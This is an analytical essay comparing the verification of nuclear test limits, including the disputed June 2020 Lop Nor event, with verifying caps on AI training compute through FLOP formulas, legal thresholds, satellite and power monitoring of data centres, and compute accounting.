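In 2002 the National Academy of Sciences concluded that the completed network would detect and identify explosions of 0.1 kilotons in hard rock anywhere in Europe, Asia, North America or North Africa. Hafemeister attributes the improvement from the previous figure of one kiloton to advances in the study of regional waves, which travel through the crust to stations relatively close to the source. Although the network was still incomplete in October 2006, seismometers in Asia, Australia, Europe and North America promptly recorded North Korea's 0.6-kiloton explosion that month.

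The figure of 0.1 kilotons assumes hard rock around the bomb. The same signal could come from a 1-kiloton explosion in deep, dry sediment or a 0.01-kiloton explosion in waterlogged ground. The figure also refers to identifying an explosion of any kind. The Academy thought that proving an explosion below a few kilotons was nuclear might require an on-site inspection unless radioactive material leaked out. Floyd was less optimistic, putting the figure at 500 tons, but the two are not directly comparable because his is a single figure for a worldwide network, while the Academy's applies to unmuffled tests in favourable rock on the northern continents.

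Access to the test site would let a verifier detect much smaller explosions. Hafemeister writes that instruments next to a site could detect a yield equal to 10 kilograms of explosive, and that two metres from an experiment they could detect less than a gram, without revealing nuclear secrets. Like the verifier of the 150-kiloton cap, a verifier who wants to check a ban close to zero therefore needs the host's cooperation, but to find out whether a test happened at all rather than how large it was.

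### The event of 22 June 2020

On 6 February 2026, the United States accused China of breaking the ban. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, alleged that China had conducted a nuclear test on 22 June 2020, prepared for tests with yields of hundreds of tons, and used muffling to conceal its testing. China called the charge groundless and a pretext for American testing. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would resume tests "on an equal basis" with other countries, and had accused both Russia and China of testing. Russia also denies testing.

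Floyd responded the same day. His *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (2026) says that the network detected no event consistent with a nuclear test at that time, and that closer analysis had not changed this finding. On 17 February, when an American official, Christopher Yeaw, gave the time as 9:18 Greenwich Mean Time and the magnitude as 2.75, Floyd (2026) added that the network had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart. Both were far below the 500-ton level, and these data alone could not show what had caused them. The two statements are compatible because the instruments had recorded something too small to identify.

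The American case, as far as it is public, relies heavily on one seismic station, Makanchi in Kazakhstan. According to VCDNP (2026), a research centre in Vienna, Yeaw told diplomats that the station had recorded a "probable explosion" at China's Lop Nor test site, with the signature of a single firing. That signature would rule out a quarry blast fired in sequence, but a single chemical explosion could produce it as well as a nuclear one.

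NORSAR, the Norwegian observatory, also found a small signal from the region at 9:18. The signal's compressional waves were strong compared with its shear waves, as they would be in an explosion. But NORSAR warned that an earthquake can look similar when only one good station has recorded it, and that the signal could not be located precisely. NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

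A search of old recordings found many seismic events missing from the official catalogue. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, compared three days of the network's data with the signals of known events in western China. The catalogue listed one event in the area, which Kitov considered too strong to mistake for a possible test. His method found 30, including 12 on 22 June. Most occurred during working hours and in places with a history of such activity, which suggests mines and other industry. Kitov worked from the date alone and did not match any of the events to the alleged test. An analyst would also still have to review his automatic results, so they are better evidence of frequent background activity than of what happened at 9:18.

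The size of the alleged test is also uncertain. American officials put it at 10 tons in September 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). If that estimate assumes the explosion was not muffled, the real yield could have been much larger. The National Academies estimated in 2012 that a cavity in rock other than salt reduces the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40, which would make the true yield 200 to 400 tons. The Academies also judged that tests below 100 tons help mainly with safety and simple low-yield designs, while tests between 100 tons and a kiloton can help improve the implosion designs used in more advanced weapons. Either yield would violate the ban, but the larger one would be much more useful to China.

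By October 2026 nobody outside the American government had confirmed the charges against China or Russia, as the association's director, Daryl Kimball, said in *The CTBT at 30* (2026). That month Yeaw told a meeting at the UN that the monitoring system was not fit to verify a limit of zero. Floyd had said much the same about the instruments. The American mission at the UN called the treaty "unverifiable", but Floyd and Kimball want it in force so that inspectors can visit doubtful sites.

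Meanwhile, France, Britain and the United States have proposed talks among the five nuclear-armed states on how to better detect tests of any yield. CNN reported that Washington and Beijing had discussed visits to each other's facilities, but Chinese officials denied having proposed any. The United States also set off chemical explosives underground on 30 September to improve its detection of small nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026).

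### A hundred warheads or none

A total ban can be easier to verify than a cap when the banned item is a durable object. In April 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union were working on a treaty that would have left each side 100 warheads on its longer-range intermediate missiles, none of them in Europe. President Reagan said in a statement (Reagan Library, 1987) that he would still prefer to eliminate the missiles. Fitzwater (1987) announced in *Statement by Assistant to the President for Press Relations Fitzwater* that the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had agreed in July to give up the last 100. By September the American draft eliminated all ground-based intermediate-range missiles on both sides.

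Under a limit of 100 warheads, an inspector who finds a missile has to know how many others exist before calling it a violation. Under a ban, once the parties have destroyed all their missiles, finding one is enough to establish a violation. But a ban doesn't make a hidden missile easier to find. The American proposal for zero, which the Reagan Library (1987) also published, came with a detailed inspection protocol.

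Nuclear tests lack this advantage of permanence. An explosion is over in an instant, and if instruments did not identify it at the time, inspectors who arrive later may find little visible evidence.

### Why a low cap is the worst of both

The table compares the three kinds of limit on nuclear tests.

| | High cap (150 kilotons) | Low cap (about 1 kiloton) | Total ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Mainly the declared test sites | The whole territory, including mines and salt deposits | Everywhere |
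| Sensitivity | Modest, since illegal tests are very large | High, since a muffled illegal test may look tiny | As high as possible, and never enough to reach zero |
| Identification | Easy | Difficult | Difficult |
| Size | Needed accurately near the limit | Needed, but with larger errors | Not needed to prove a violation |

Under a low cap, the verifier has to search for faint signals, as under a ban, and also measure them, as under a high cap. Suppose the limit is one kiloton and a state secretly sets off a fully muffled five-kiloton explosion. If muffling makes the signal 70 times weaker, it looks like that of a 70-ton explosion. Proving that the event was nuclear would settle the matter under a ban, but under the cap the verifier still does not know whether it was a small lawful test or a muffled illegal one.

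Yield estimates are less accurate for small explosions, partly because the share of their energy that reaches the surrounding rock varies more. OTA suggested reducing the error by confining such tests to ground below the water table, where energy passes into the rock more efficiently. Confining all lawful tests to declared and calibrated sites would also help. The verifier would then enforce the cap only at those sites and a ban in the rest of the country, where any nuclear explosion would be illegal whatever its size.

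A low cap has one advantage over a ban, since negotiators can choose the number. If they set it above the yield at which monitoring becomes unreliable, the explosions too small to identify are legal anyway. Most of the experts OTA consulted thought a cap of about 5 kilotons would meet this condition in the Soviet Union, given monitoring stations inside the country and strict rules on testing. But a state may then legally conduct the small tests that a ban would forbid.

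## Counting the operations in a training run

In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to tell the US government when they trained an AI model with more than 10^26 operations. The aim was to identify the most capable models early, and a developer can estimate the size of a training run before there is a model to test. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. By then the European Union had written a lower figure into its AI Act, and California put 10^26 into its own law later that year.

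### Thresholds in law

Under the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is only presumed to pose systemic risk. Its provider must notify the European Commission but may argue that the model does not pose such a risk. The Commission can also classify a model trained with fewer operations as posing systemic risk.

The figure dates from 2023, and many people want to raise it. CCIA, an industry group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, called it outdated (Euronews, 2025). In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had also urged a change, and that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 within months. The EU amended the Act in May 2026, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act*, but did not change this number. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives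 the text as of 27 July, still has 10^25 and requires the Commission to revise it when necessary.

California's first attempt, the 2024 bill SB 1047, would have covered a model trained with more than 10^26 operations only if the computing also cost more than $100 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, which he signed in September 2025, has no cost test. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", counting those used in any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with rewards for success). Developers must publish a transparency report when they release such a model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish a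 plan for managing catastrophic risks.

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which uses the same 10^26 figure, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes a broadly similar law passed in Illinois. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) says the Illinois law takes effect in 2027.

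The numbers in the European, Californian and New York laws are all reporting thresholds. A developer that isn't sure whether it has crossed one can file the reports anyway, so a counting error of 20 or 30 percent does little harm.

### Proposed caps

Under a cap, the same mistake could determine whether a model is legal. Koopmanschap and Barten surveyed eight proposals for international control of AI and found four that would forbid training above a stated number of operations. These are the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre. The other four papers focus on verification methods and don't set a number.

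| Proposal | Forbids training above | Requires a licence or monitoring above |
|---|---|---|
| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (MIRI) | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 10^25 FLOP | No figure |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |

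The highest cap is a thousand times the lowest. MIRI's would forbid training at a tenth of the EU's notification threshold, while the two caps of 10^27 operations would allow runs ten times California's threshold. Two of the proposals also limit operations per second, and MIRI's separately limits further training of an existing model to 10^23 operations.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues for a low cap because nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous, and a cap set too high would be far worse than one set too low. Better algorithms and data also make a model of a given size more capable each year. The treaty would have ruled out models that anyone can already download. The paper cites estimates of about 4 × 10^24 operations for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B.

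### Counting from the model

The first way to count uses only the design of the model and the amount of data. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it, nearly all of them weights. As a token passes through the network, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, or two operations. The computer then works backwards through the network to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

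C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens,

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This run would exceed MIRI's cap about sixfold and comply with the other three. It would also fall below every legal threshold above.

D counts a token each time the model trains on it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) set out how companies should estimate training compute, with worked examples. One model in the examples trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times, so its D is about 10 trillion. The number of parameters alone is a poor guide to training compute. In the examples, a model with 600 million parameters and 36 trillion tokens took 1.3 × 10^23 operations, while one with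 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens took only 7.5 × 10^22.

The formula applies to dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many recent models are divided into parts, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. For these models, P should be the number of parameters each token uses. A model with 700 billion parameters that uses a tenth of them at a time takes about as many operations to train as the dense model above. Putting all 700 billion into the formula would give 6.3 × 10^25 operations and wrongly place the model above the EU threshold.

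The formula also leaves out the work of comparing each token with the earlier ones in the same passage, which grows with the length of the passage. This hardly matters at ordinary lengths, but the Commission's footnote misstates when it can be ignored. The footnote calls the omission negligible if the number of parameters is well above one twelfth of the number of tokens in a passage, which is true of any modern language model. The 2020 paper it cites, by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, compares the passage length with the width of the network's layers, which is far smaller than the number of parameters. With a width of 8,192, the omitted work equals the counted work for passages of about 98,000 tokens. Developers usually do most of their training on much shorter passages, so the total is rarely off by that much, but a final stage on long passages could add some uncounted work.

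### Counting from the hardware

The second way starts from the machines. The Commission gives this formula:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips and L the length of the run in seconds. H is the peak rate of each chip in FLOP/s, and U is the share of that peak the chips achieve on average. U is always well below 100 percent, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from other chips.

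Suppose a developer trains the 70-billion-parameter model on 16,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, and achieves 40 percent of peak. Together the chips perform 6.4 × 10^18 useful operations per second, so the run's 6.3 × 10^24 operations take about 984,000 seconds, or a little over 11 days. Someone with records of the number of chips, their peak speed, the running time and the utilisation could multiply these to get the same total without knowing anything about the model.

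Anyone with access to the building can establish N, L and H fairly easily. U is harder to establish because it depends on how well the engineers have written their software and on what the chips were doing from hour to hour. The same chips running for the same 11 days would perform 4.7 × 10^24 operations at 30 percent utilisation and 7.9 × 10^24 at 50 percent. The only firm ceiling is the figure for 100 percent, 1.6 × 10^25, which is above the EU threshold and two of the four proposed caps. In its two hardware examples, even the Commission knew only the hours of chip time the developers had reported and had to assume a utilisation of 50 percent.

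### Why the two counts disagree

The two methods agree in the worked case because its figures are consistent. With real records they will often disagree, partly because they include different things.

A count from the hardware depends on the number format the chips used. Chips can store a number in 16 bits, for instance, or in 8, which is less precise but faster. A chip that reaches 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers can typically do about twice that with 8-bit ones, so the analyst has to use the peak for the right format. If the chips ran in 8-bit format and the analyst assumed 16-bit, the estimate would be about half the true figure at the same utilisation. Many runs mix formats, and the analyst then needs a record of how much work the chips did in each. Switching formats does not affect a count from the model, because the Commission tells developers to count every operation equally, whatever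 the format.

Repeated calculations cause another gap. The backward stage needs intermediate results from the forward stage, but storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard them and calculate them again. Repeating the whole forward stage adds two operations per parameter per token, so the chips perform eight instead of six. In the worked case, they would carry out 8.4 × 10^24 operations, compared with 6.3 × 10^24 under the first formula. An engineer would report a utilisation of 40 percent if counting only the six operations, or 53 percent if counting all eight. Both figures would be correct, so a reported utilisation is of little use to a verifier who doesn't know which definition the engineer used.

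When a chip fails during a run, engineers restart from the last saved copy of the model, and the chips repeat the steps done since that copy was saved. Sometimes a developer abandons a run altogether. In both cases, the hardware's records include the hours spent on the lost work, but a formula based on the finished model leaves that work out.

The first formula can also leave out computation used to produce the training data. Suppose the developer uses a 70-billion-parameter model to generate 5 trillion tokens of training text and keeps the best half a trillion. Generating text takes only the forward stage, at two operations per parameter per token, so this adds 7 × 10^23 operations, or 11 percent of the main run. Someone who knew only how many tokens the new model trained on would miss most of these operations.

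### What the Commission tells developers to count

Because of these differences, a legal threshold needs rules about what belongs in the total. To decide whether a model poses systemic risk, the European Commission (2025) uses cumulative compute, meaning all the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. It declined to list everything that counts because methods change too fast, but its guidelines settle several cases.

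| Computation | Counted? |
|---|---|
| Initial training, fine-tuning and anything else that directly changes the parameters | Yes |
| Generating synthetic training data that isn't public, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Training other models whose weights the developer has merged into this one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a "parent" model that this one learned to imitate | No |
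| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning | No |
| Tests of the model, and research or failed experiments that only taught the staff something | No |
| Recalculating intermediate results to save memory | No |

The exclusions make sense for a reporting rule, which is supposed to identify capable models without burdening companies with too much bookkeeping, but some would be awkward in a cap. If recalculation were excluded, for example, an inspector would need the developer's help to subtract those operations, because a meter on the chips would count them along with all the others. Counting every operation would be easier for the inspector but would penalise developers who recalculate to save memory. There would also be disputes over which runs to add together.

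Developers may use either formula, or another method, as long as in their best judgement the result is accurate to within 30 percent of the figure they report. They must be able to explain their assumptions and the remaining uncertainty. The Commission allows the margin partly because developers may have to estimate the figure before training is complete.

A reported 8 × 10^24 could therefore stand for anything from 5.6 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25, and the top of that range is over the EU threshold. For any report between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25, the model could be on either side of the threshold. The margin resembles the factor of 1.3 that American officials claimed for CORRTEX, but that factor described how far off the other side's measurement would be, at most, 95 times in 100. The Commission's margin has no stated confidence level, and it applies to the developer's own estimate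 from its own records. A developer with good logs could do far better than 30 percent, and the margin would not constrain one that wanted to deceive.

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) also compared the two methods in a study for the Commission's research service, in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, and called for standard ways of applying them. Standard rules would stop two honest developers from reporting different totals for the same run, but they would not help much against a dishonest developer.

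### Records in the developer's hands

Both formulas need facts that the developer holds, and existing laws mostly rely on the developer's word for them. In California, a developer's transparency report must include the model's release date, languages and intended uses, among other things, but not the number of operations. Outsiders have disagreed about which developers the law covers. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported estimates that a few models had passed 10^26 operations, while Brookings wrote that none had. If Anthropic's recent statement about its Claude models is right and includes all the training that California counts, most of the models the company released in 2026 were not frontier models under SB 53.

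The legislature seems to have noticed the difficulty. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and to consider whether parties other than the developer can verify who is covered. An earlier version of the bill also required independent audits from 2030, but its supporters removed that requirement to meet objections, according to a California Assembly analysis. Moses (2026) notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that nothing in California requires AI companies to undergo audits. In September 2026 Newsom asked state agencies for recommendations, due in November, on mandatory independent verification.

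The European Commission has more power. Since 2 August 2026 it can demand information, evaluate models itself and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when those powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Evaluating a model shows what it can do, and an official with access to the weights could also count the parameters. But the finished model contains no reliable record of how many tokens it was trained on, so the official would still depend on the developer's logs for D.

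Fines and the risk of an insider leak may well be enough to keep developers honest about a reporting threshold, since they gain little by lying. A cap would give a developer, or a government behind it, a much stronger reason to lie, as the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests did for governments.

Using both formulas on the same run would make lying harder. Suppose the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model wants to pass under MIRI's cap of 10^24. It can't easily hide the parameter count from someone who has the weights, so it declares 2.3 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion. The verifier knows from other evidence that 16,000 chips were at work for 11 days, and calculates that they must have run at about 6 percent of their peak. That is suspiciously low, but the developer says the chips spent most of those days on small experiments and on serving customers.

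To test that answer, the verifier needs evidence the developer did not write. Koopmanschap and Barten list two kinds of audit for a declared run. In the first, the verifier reruns part of the declared work and checks that the result matches. In the second, the developer supplies a cryptographic proof of training, a mathematical record designed to be very hard to forge, which shows that the declared computation produced the finished weights. Of the four proposals with caps, MIRI's includes the first kind and Aguirre's includes the second. The other two, *A Narrow Path* and Al Ramiah's proposal, include neither and would rely on measures such as on-site inspectors and requiring companies that rent out computing power to check who their customers are.

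Such an audit could show that the declared run took place as described, but the 16,000 chips may also have done work that the developer did not declare. The verifier would still have to account for the chips' remaining time and for any undeclared chips in other buildings.

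## What outsiders can learn about a data centre's use

The 1974 treaty relied on national technical means. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) applies the term to ways of monitoring AI that need little or no access to the other side's facilities. Its examples include satellite and infrared images, electricity use, customs records, financial transactions and whistleblowers. With these methods, an outsider can find a large data centre and estimate its capacity fairly well, but can learn much less about what the chips inside have computed.

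### Finding a large site

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the institute, which tracks the AI industry, compiles a public catalogue of large data centres. Its analysts start with news reports, company announcements, building permits and earlier research, then examine satellite images. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and saw that the buildings matched those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

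The equipment around an AI data centre distinguishes it from a warehouse. Cooling units with fans sit beside the building or on its roof, backup diesel generators stand in rows alongside it, and there is usually an electrical substation nearby. Thermal images from drones help show when a site has started running.

Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. They rely on Joshua Clymer's classifier of satellite images, which found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that size. At 1 megawatt, a data centre's cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or a supermarket. The evidence is thin because it comes from one study with so few small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better.

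Electricity records have a similar weakness, because large data centres draw power steadily day and night, but so do smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines, some of which use hundreds of megawatts. A state could also hide a site by putting it underground, pumping its heat into a large body of water, or building it inside a power plant. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can confidently rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though the larger ones would be difficult to conceal.

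Epoch AI estimated on 3 December 2026 that its catalogue covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. This figure does not measure how much can be found, because the institute mostly lists American sites that began operating in 2024 or later and works largely from public sources.

Investigators can also trace chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI had done this for 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could reduce the number with no known owner to about a million. That would limit the size of any hidden cluster, but if each chip sustained 4 × 10^14 operations per second, a million of them would still reach 10^27 operations, the highest of the proposed caps, in 29 days. They would be very hard to hide in one place, though, because they would draw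 about a gigawatt.

Trade records show roughly where chips go. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. Trade records can also expose smuggling. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes trade data suggesting that $3 billion worth of chips reached China illegally through Malaysia. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, tracking chips is more reliable than searching for secret buildings, partly because developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites.

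### Estimating its capacity

Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, so the cooling equipment indicates how much power the computers draw. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of each cooling unit from its type, its floor area and the number and diameter of its fans, and then calculates:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

IT power is the power the computing equipment uses. The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit gave almost exactly the same figure.

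The method can produce large errors if the analyst misidentifies the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook the coolers for another type and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Some Amazon buildings have no obvious external cooling. Analysts therefore compare several kinds of evidence where they can. For each building at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, estimates of total power from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as an independent check on permits and company publications, which it describes as insufficient by themselves.

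Epoch AI expects its estimates of IT power to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time. Seismologists stated their errors at 95 percent confidence. If Epoch AI's errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, its factor at 95 percent is about 1.67. That is a little worse than the 1.5 that most seismologists claimed for Soviet tests in the 1980s, and better than the official factor of two.

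Converting power into operations per second adds more error, because the analyst has to know which chips the site uses. When nobody has disclosed this, Epoch AI infers it from the owner's purchases, assuming chips go into service about three months after their sale. Still, for a large site that nobody is hiding, an outsider can estimate capacity about as well as the Americans could estimate yield. But capacity is the rate at which a site can perform operations, while a cap on training limits the total number performed.

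### What the capacity leaves open

Suppose a site has 100,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations per second, about 40 percent of an H100's peak speed with 16-bit numbers. The whole site then performs 4 × 10^19 operations per second. The table shows how long it would need for a training run of each size.

| Size of the run | Time needed |
|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 6.9 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2.9 days |
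| 10^26 FLOP | 29 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | 289 days |

In a full year the site could perform about 1.3 × 10^27 operations. It could use them all for one training run that exceeded every proposed cap, for twelve successive runs of 10^26 each, or for answering customers' questions without training anything. From outside, the building would look much the same in each case. Epoch AI notes that companies may use the same data centre to experiment with, train and deploy models. Outsiders often do not know whose models a site is running, because AI companies rent capacity under secret arrangements.

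A more accurate estimate of the site's capacity would not show how large its biggest single run was. If the estimate is off by up to a factor of 1.4, the site's yearly total is between 0.9 and 1.8 × 10^27 operations, but the biggest run could be anywhere from zero to that total.

Measuring the electricity over a whole year would help somewhat more, because it would show how heavily the site had been used. Wasil and colleagues think a verifier could convert a data centre's energy use into an approximate number of operations, though perhaps only well enough to detect large violations. But the result would be a total for the whole building, so under a cap of 10^26 operations per run, it would not distinguish twelve lawful runs from one illegal run twelve times as large as each.

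A company's spending is also a very poor guide to the size of its training runs. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At an assumed three dollars per chip-hour and the speed in the example, that would buy nearly 5 × 10^27 operations. Yet most of the models Anthropic released that year took less than 10^26 operations each to train.

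This is why *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats searching for hidden data centres and accounting for known ones as separate tasks. It counts satellite images only as a less robust supplement to other methods.

### Sites too small to break a cap

An upper bound on capacity is enough to clear a small site. If its chips could not have reached the cap in the time available, even at full speed, the verifier doesn't need to know what they were doing.

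To be certain, the verifier has to use the chips' peak speed instead of a typical one. An H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second with 8-bit numbers, nearly five times the rate in the example. No real training run sustains that rate for a year, but the verifier does not know the developer's actual speed. The next table shows how many H100s would just reach each cap in a year at peak speed, and approximately how much power they would draw.

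| Cap per run | Chips needed | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 16 | 16 kilowatts |
| 10^25 FLOP | 160 | 160 kilowatts |
| 10^26 FLOP | 1,600 | 1.6 megawatts |
| 10^27 FLOP | 16,000 | 16 megawatts |

Only the last of these sites is above the 10 megawatts at which satellite detection becomes reliable. Under a cap of 10^27, a site of H100s too small for satellites to find reliably would also be too small to break the cap within a year. Under a lower cap, a site could be large enough to break it and still be hard to find. MIRI's draft treaty has the lowest cap, so it would start monitoring at the equivalent of 16 H100s.

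Clearing a site because it is small also requires a time limit, since a smaller site can reach the same total by running for longer. It requires confidence that the site is not sharing a run with other sites. The power figures also change as newer chips perform more operations per watt.

### Guessing the size of a particular model

Some outsiders estimate the training compute of individual models instead of studying the buildings. If a developer has published the number of parameters and training tokens, or the number of chips and the length of the run, outsiders can use the formulas the European Commission gives developers. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains that papers often do not report training compute directly, so the institute has to work it out from other information. Epoch AI rates its confidence in each figure, and according to its *Changelog*, those ratings have referred to 90 percent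 confidence intervals since June 2024.

Developers of the leading commercial models usually keep both the design and the length of training secret, so outsiders have to reason from indirect evidence such as a model's price and the hardware its developer is known to use. In a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the web forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov recalled estimating that the initial training of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models took 3 × 10^26 operations. He had checked the model's supposed size against the profit Anthropic would make from serving it to customers.

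He was revising the guess because Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, had announced the day before in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the year's Claude models were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations and that public estimates were typically too high. Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish added that the figure included the later stages of training as well as the first.

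Nesov kept the method and changed the assumptions. "Active" parameters are those that each token uses.

| Assumption | Earlier | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Number format | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Share of the chips' peak achieved | 60 to 70 percent | About 40 percent |

If a model is trained on r tokens per active parameter, the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D becomes C ≈ 6 × r × P². The earlier assumptions give 3.0 × 10^26 operations and the revised ones 7.3 × 10^25, about a quarter as many. Because P is squared, cutting the number of active parameters by less than a third halves the total. The last two rows of the table don't enter this formula, but they affect how large a model would fit its price and the available hardware.

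Both sets of assumptions were plausible, and Nesov had no way to tell from outside which was closer to the truth. Kaplan's statement did not settle the size of any one model either. Nesov pointed out that "most" still allowed Anthropic's largest models, Fable and Mythos, to have used more than 10^26.

A model's quality is also a poor guide to how many operations its training took. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that some of the models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations set new performance records, which Kaplan attributed to rapid improvement in algorithms. An outsider who assumed that better models take more operations to train would have overestimated the number used for these.

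### The comparison with Soviet yields

American analysts had also overestimated the size of explosions in Kazakhstan, which they could not measure directly, by applying a formula from Nevada. In both cases, a wrong assumption could push a whole series of estimates in the same direction and make lawful activity look illegal. Under a cap of 10^26, Claude Opus 4 would have been at three times the limit by Nesov's earlier estimate but within it by his revised one.

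But the seismologists had a recording of every test, and a larger explosion produced larger waves. By comparing different waves from the same event, they could also infer much of the bias in their estimates without Soviet help. Computation produces no comparable signal. Chips give off heat and draw current, but these show how hard the chips are working at a given moment, and nothing visible from a distance marks where one training run ends and another begins. Researchers can learn more from measurements taken close to a chip. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes recording a chip's current to check its work against the operator's declaration, but the probe has to be clamped to the chip's power supply, inside the building.

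Calibration would also be less useful for AI models than for nuclear tests, where the rock at a site stayed the same from one explosion to the next. If Anthropic disclosed the exact totals for ten models, outsiders could correct their assumptions about those ten, but the corrections would hold for an eleventh only if the company trained it in much the same way. Companies often change their methods, and one that wanted to hide a violation could change them on purpose.

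Outsiders also have no good way to test a correction from the developer. Seismologists could check some of the yields the Soviets published against their own recordings, but nobody outside Anthropic has anything similar to compare with Kaplan's figure. His figure may well be right, but a developer that had broken a cap would have good reason to make the same statement. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* concedes that the world cannot see what happens inside AI companies. Anthropic has begun to publish how it divides its compute among uses, and it plans to let independent evaluators monitor those figures from inside the company.

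## Accounting for computation inside a declared data centre

An outsider can estimate how fast a data centre computes, but not what it has computed. To learn that, a verifier needs people or instruments inside the building, much as the Americans needed a crew and a cable beside the bomb to measure an explosion with CORRTEX. But no single instrument can measure a training run that way, because the chips also do other work. Researchers have therefore proposed compute accounting, in which the developer declares everything its chips did, the verifier checks the declarations, and the computation left unexplained limits how large a secret run could have been.

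### Snapshots of the weights

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed a design that several later schemes draw on. At random moments, software built into each AI chip would briefly stop the chip, copy the model weights in its memory, and calculate a hash of them, a short code that in practice only those exact weights could produce. The chip would store the hash, and the developer would keep the weights.

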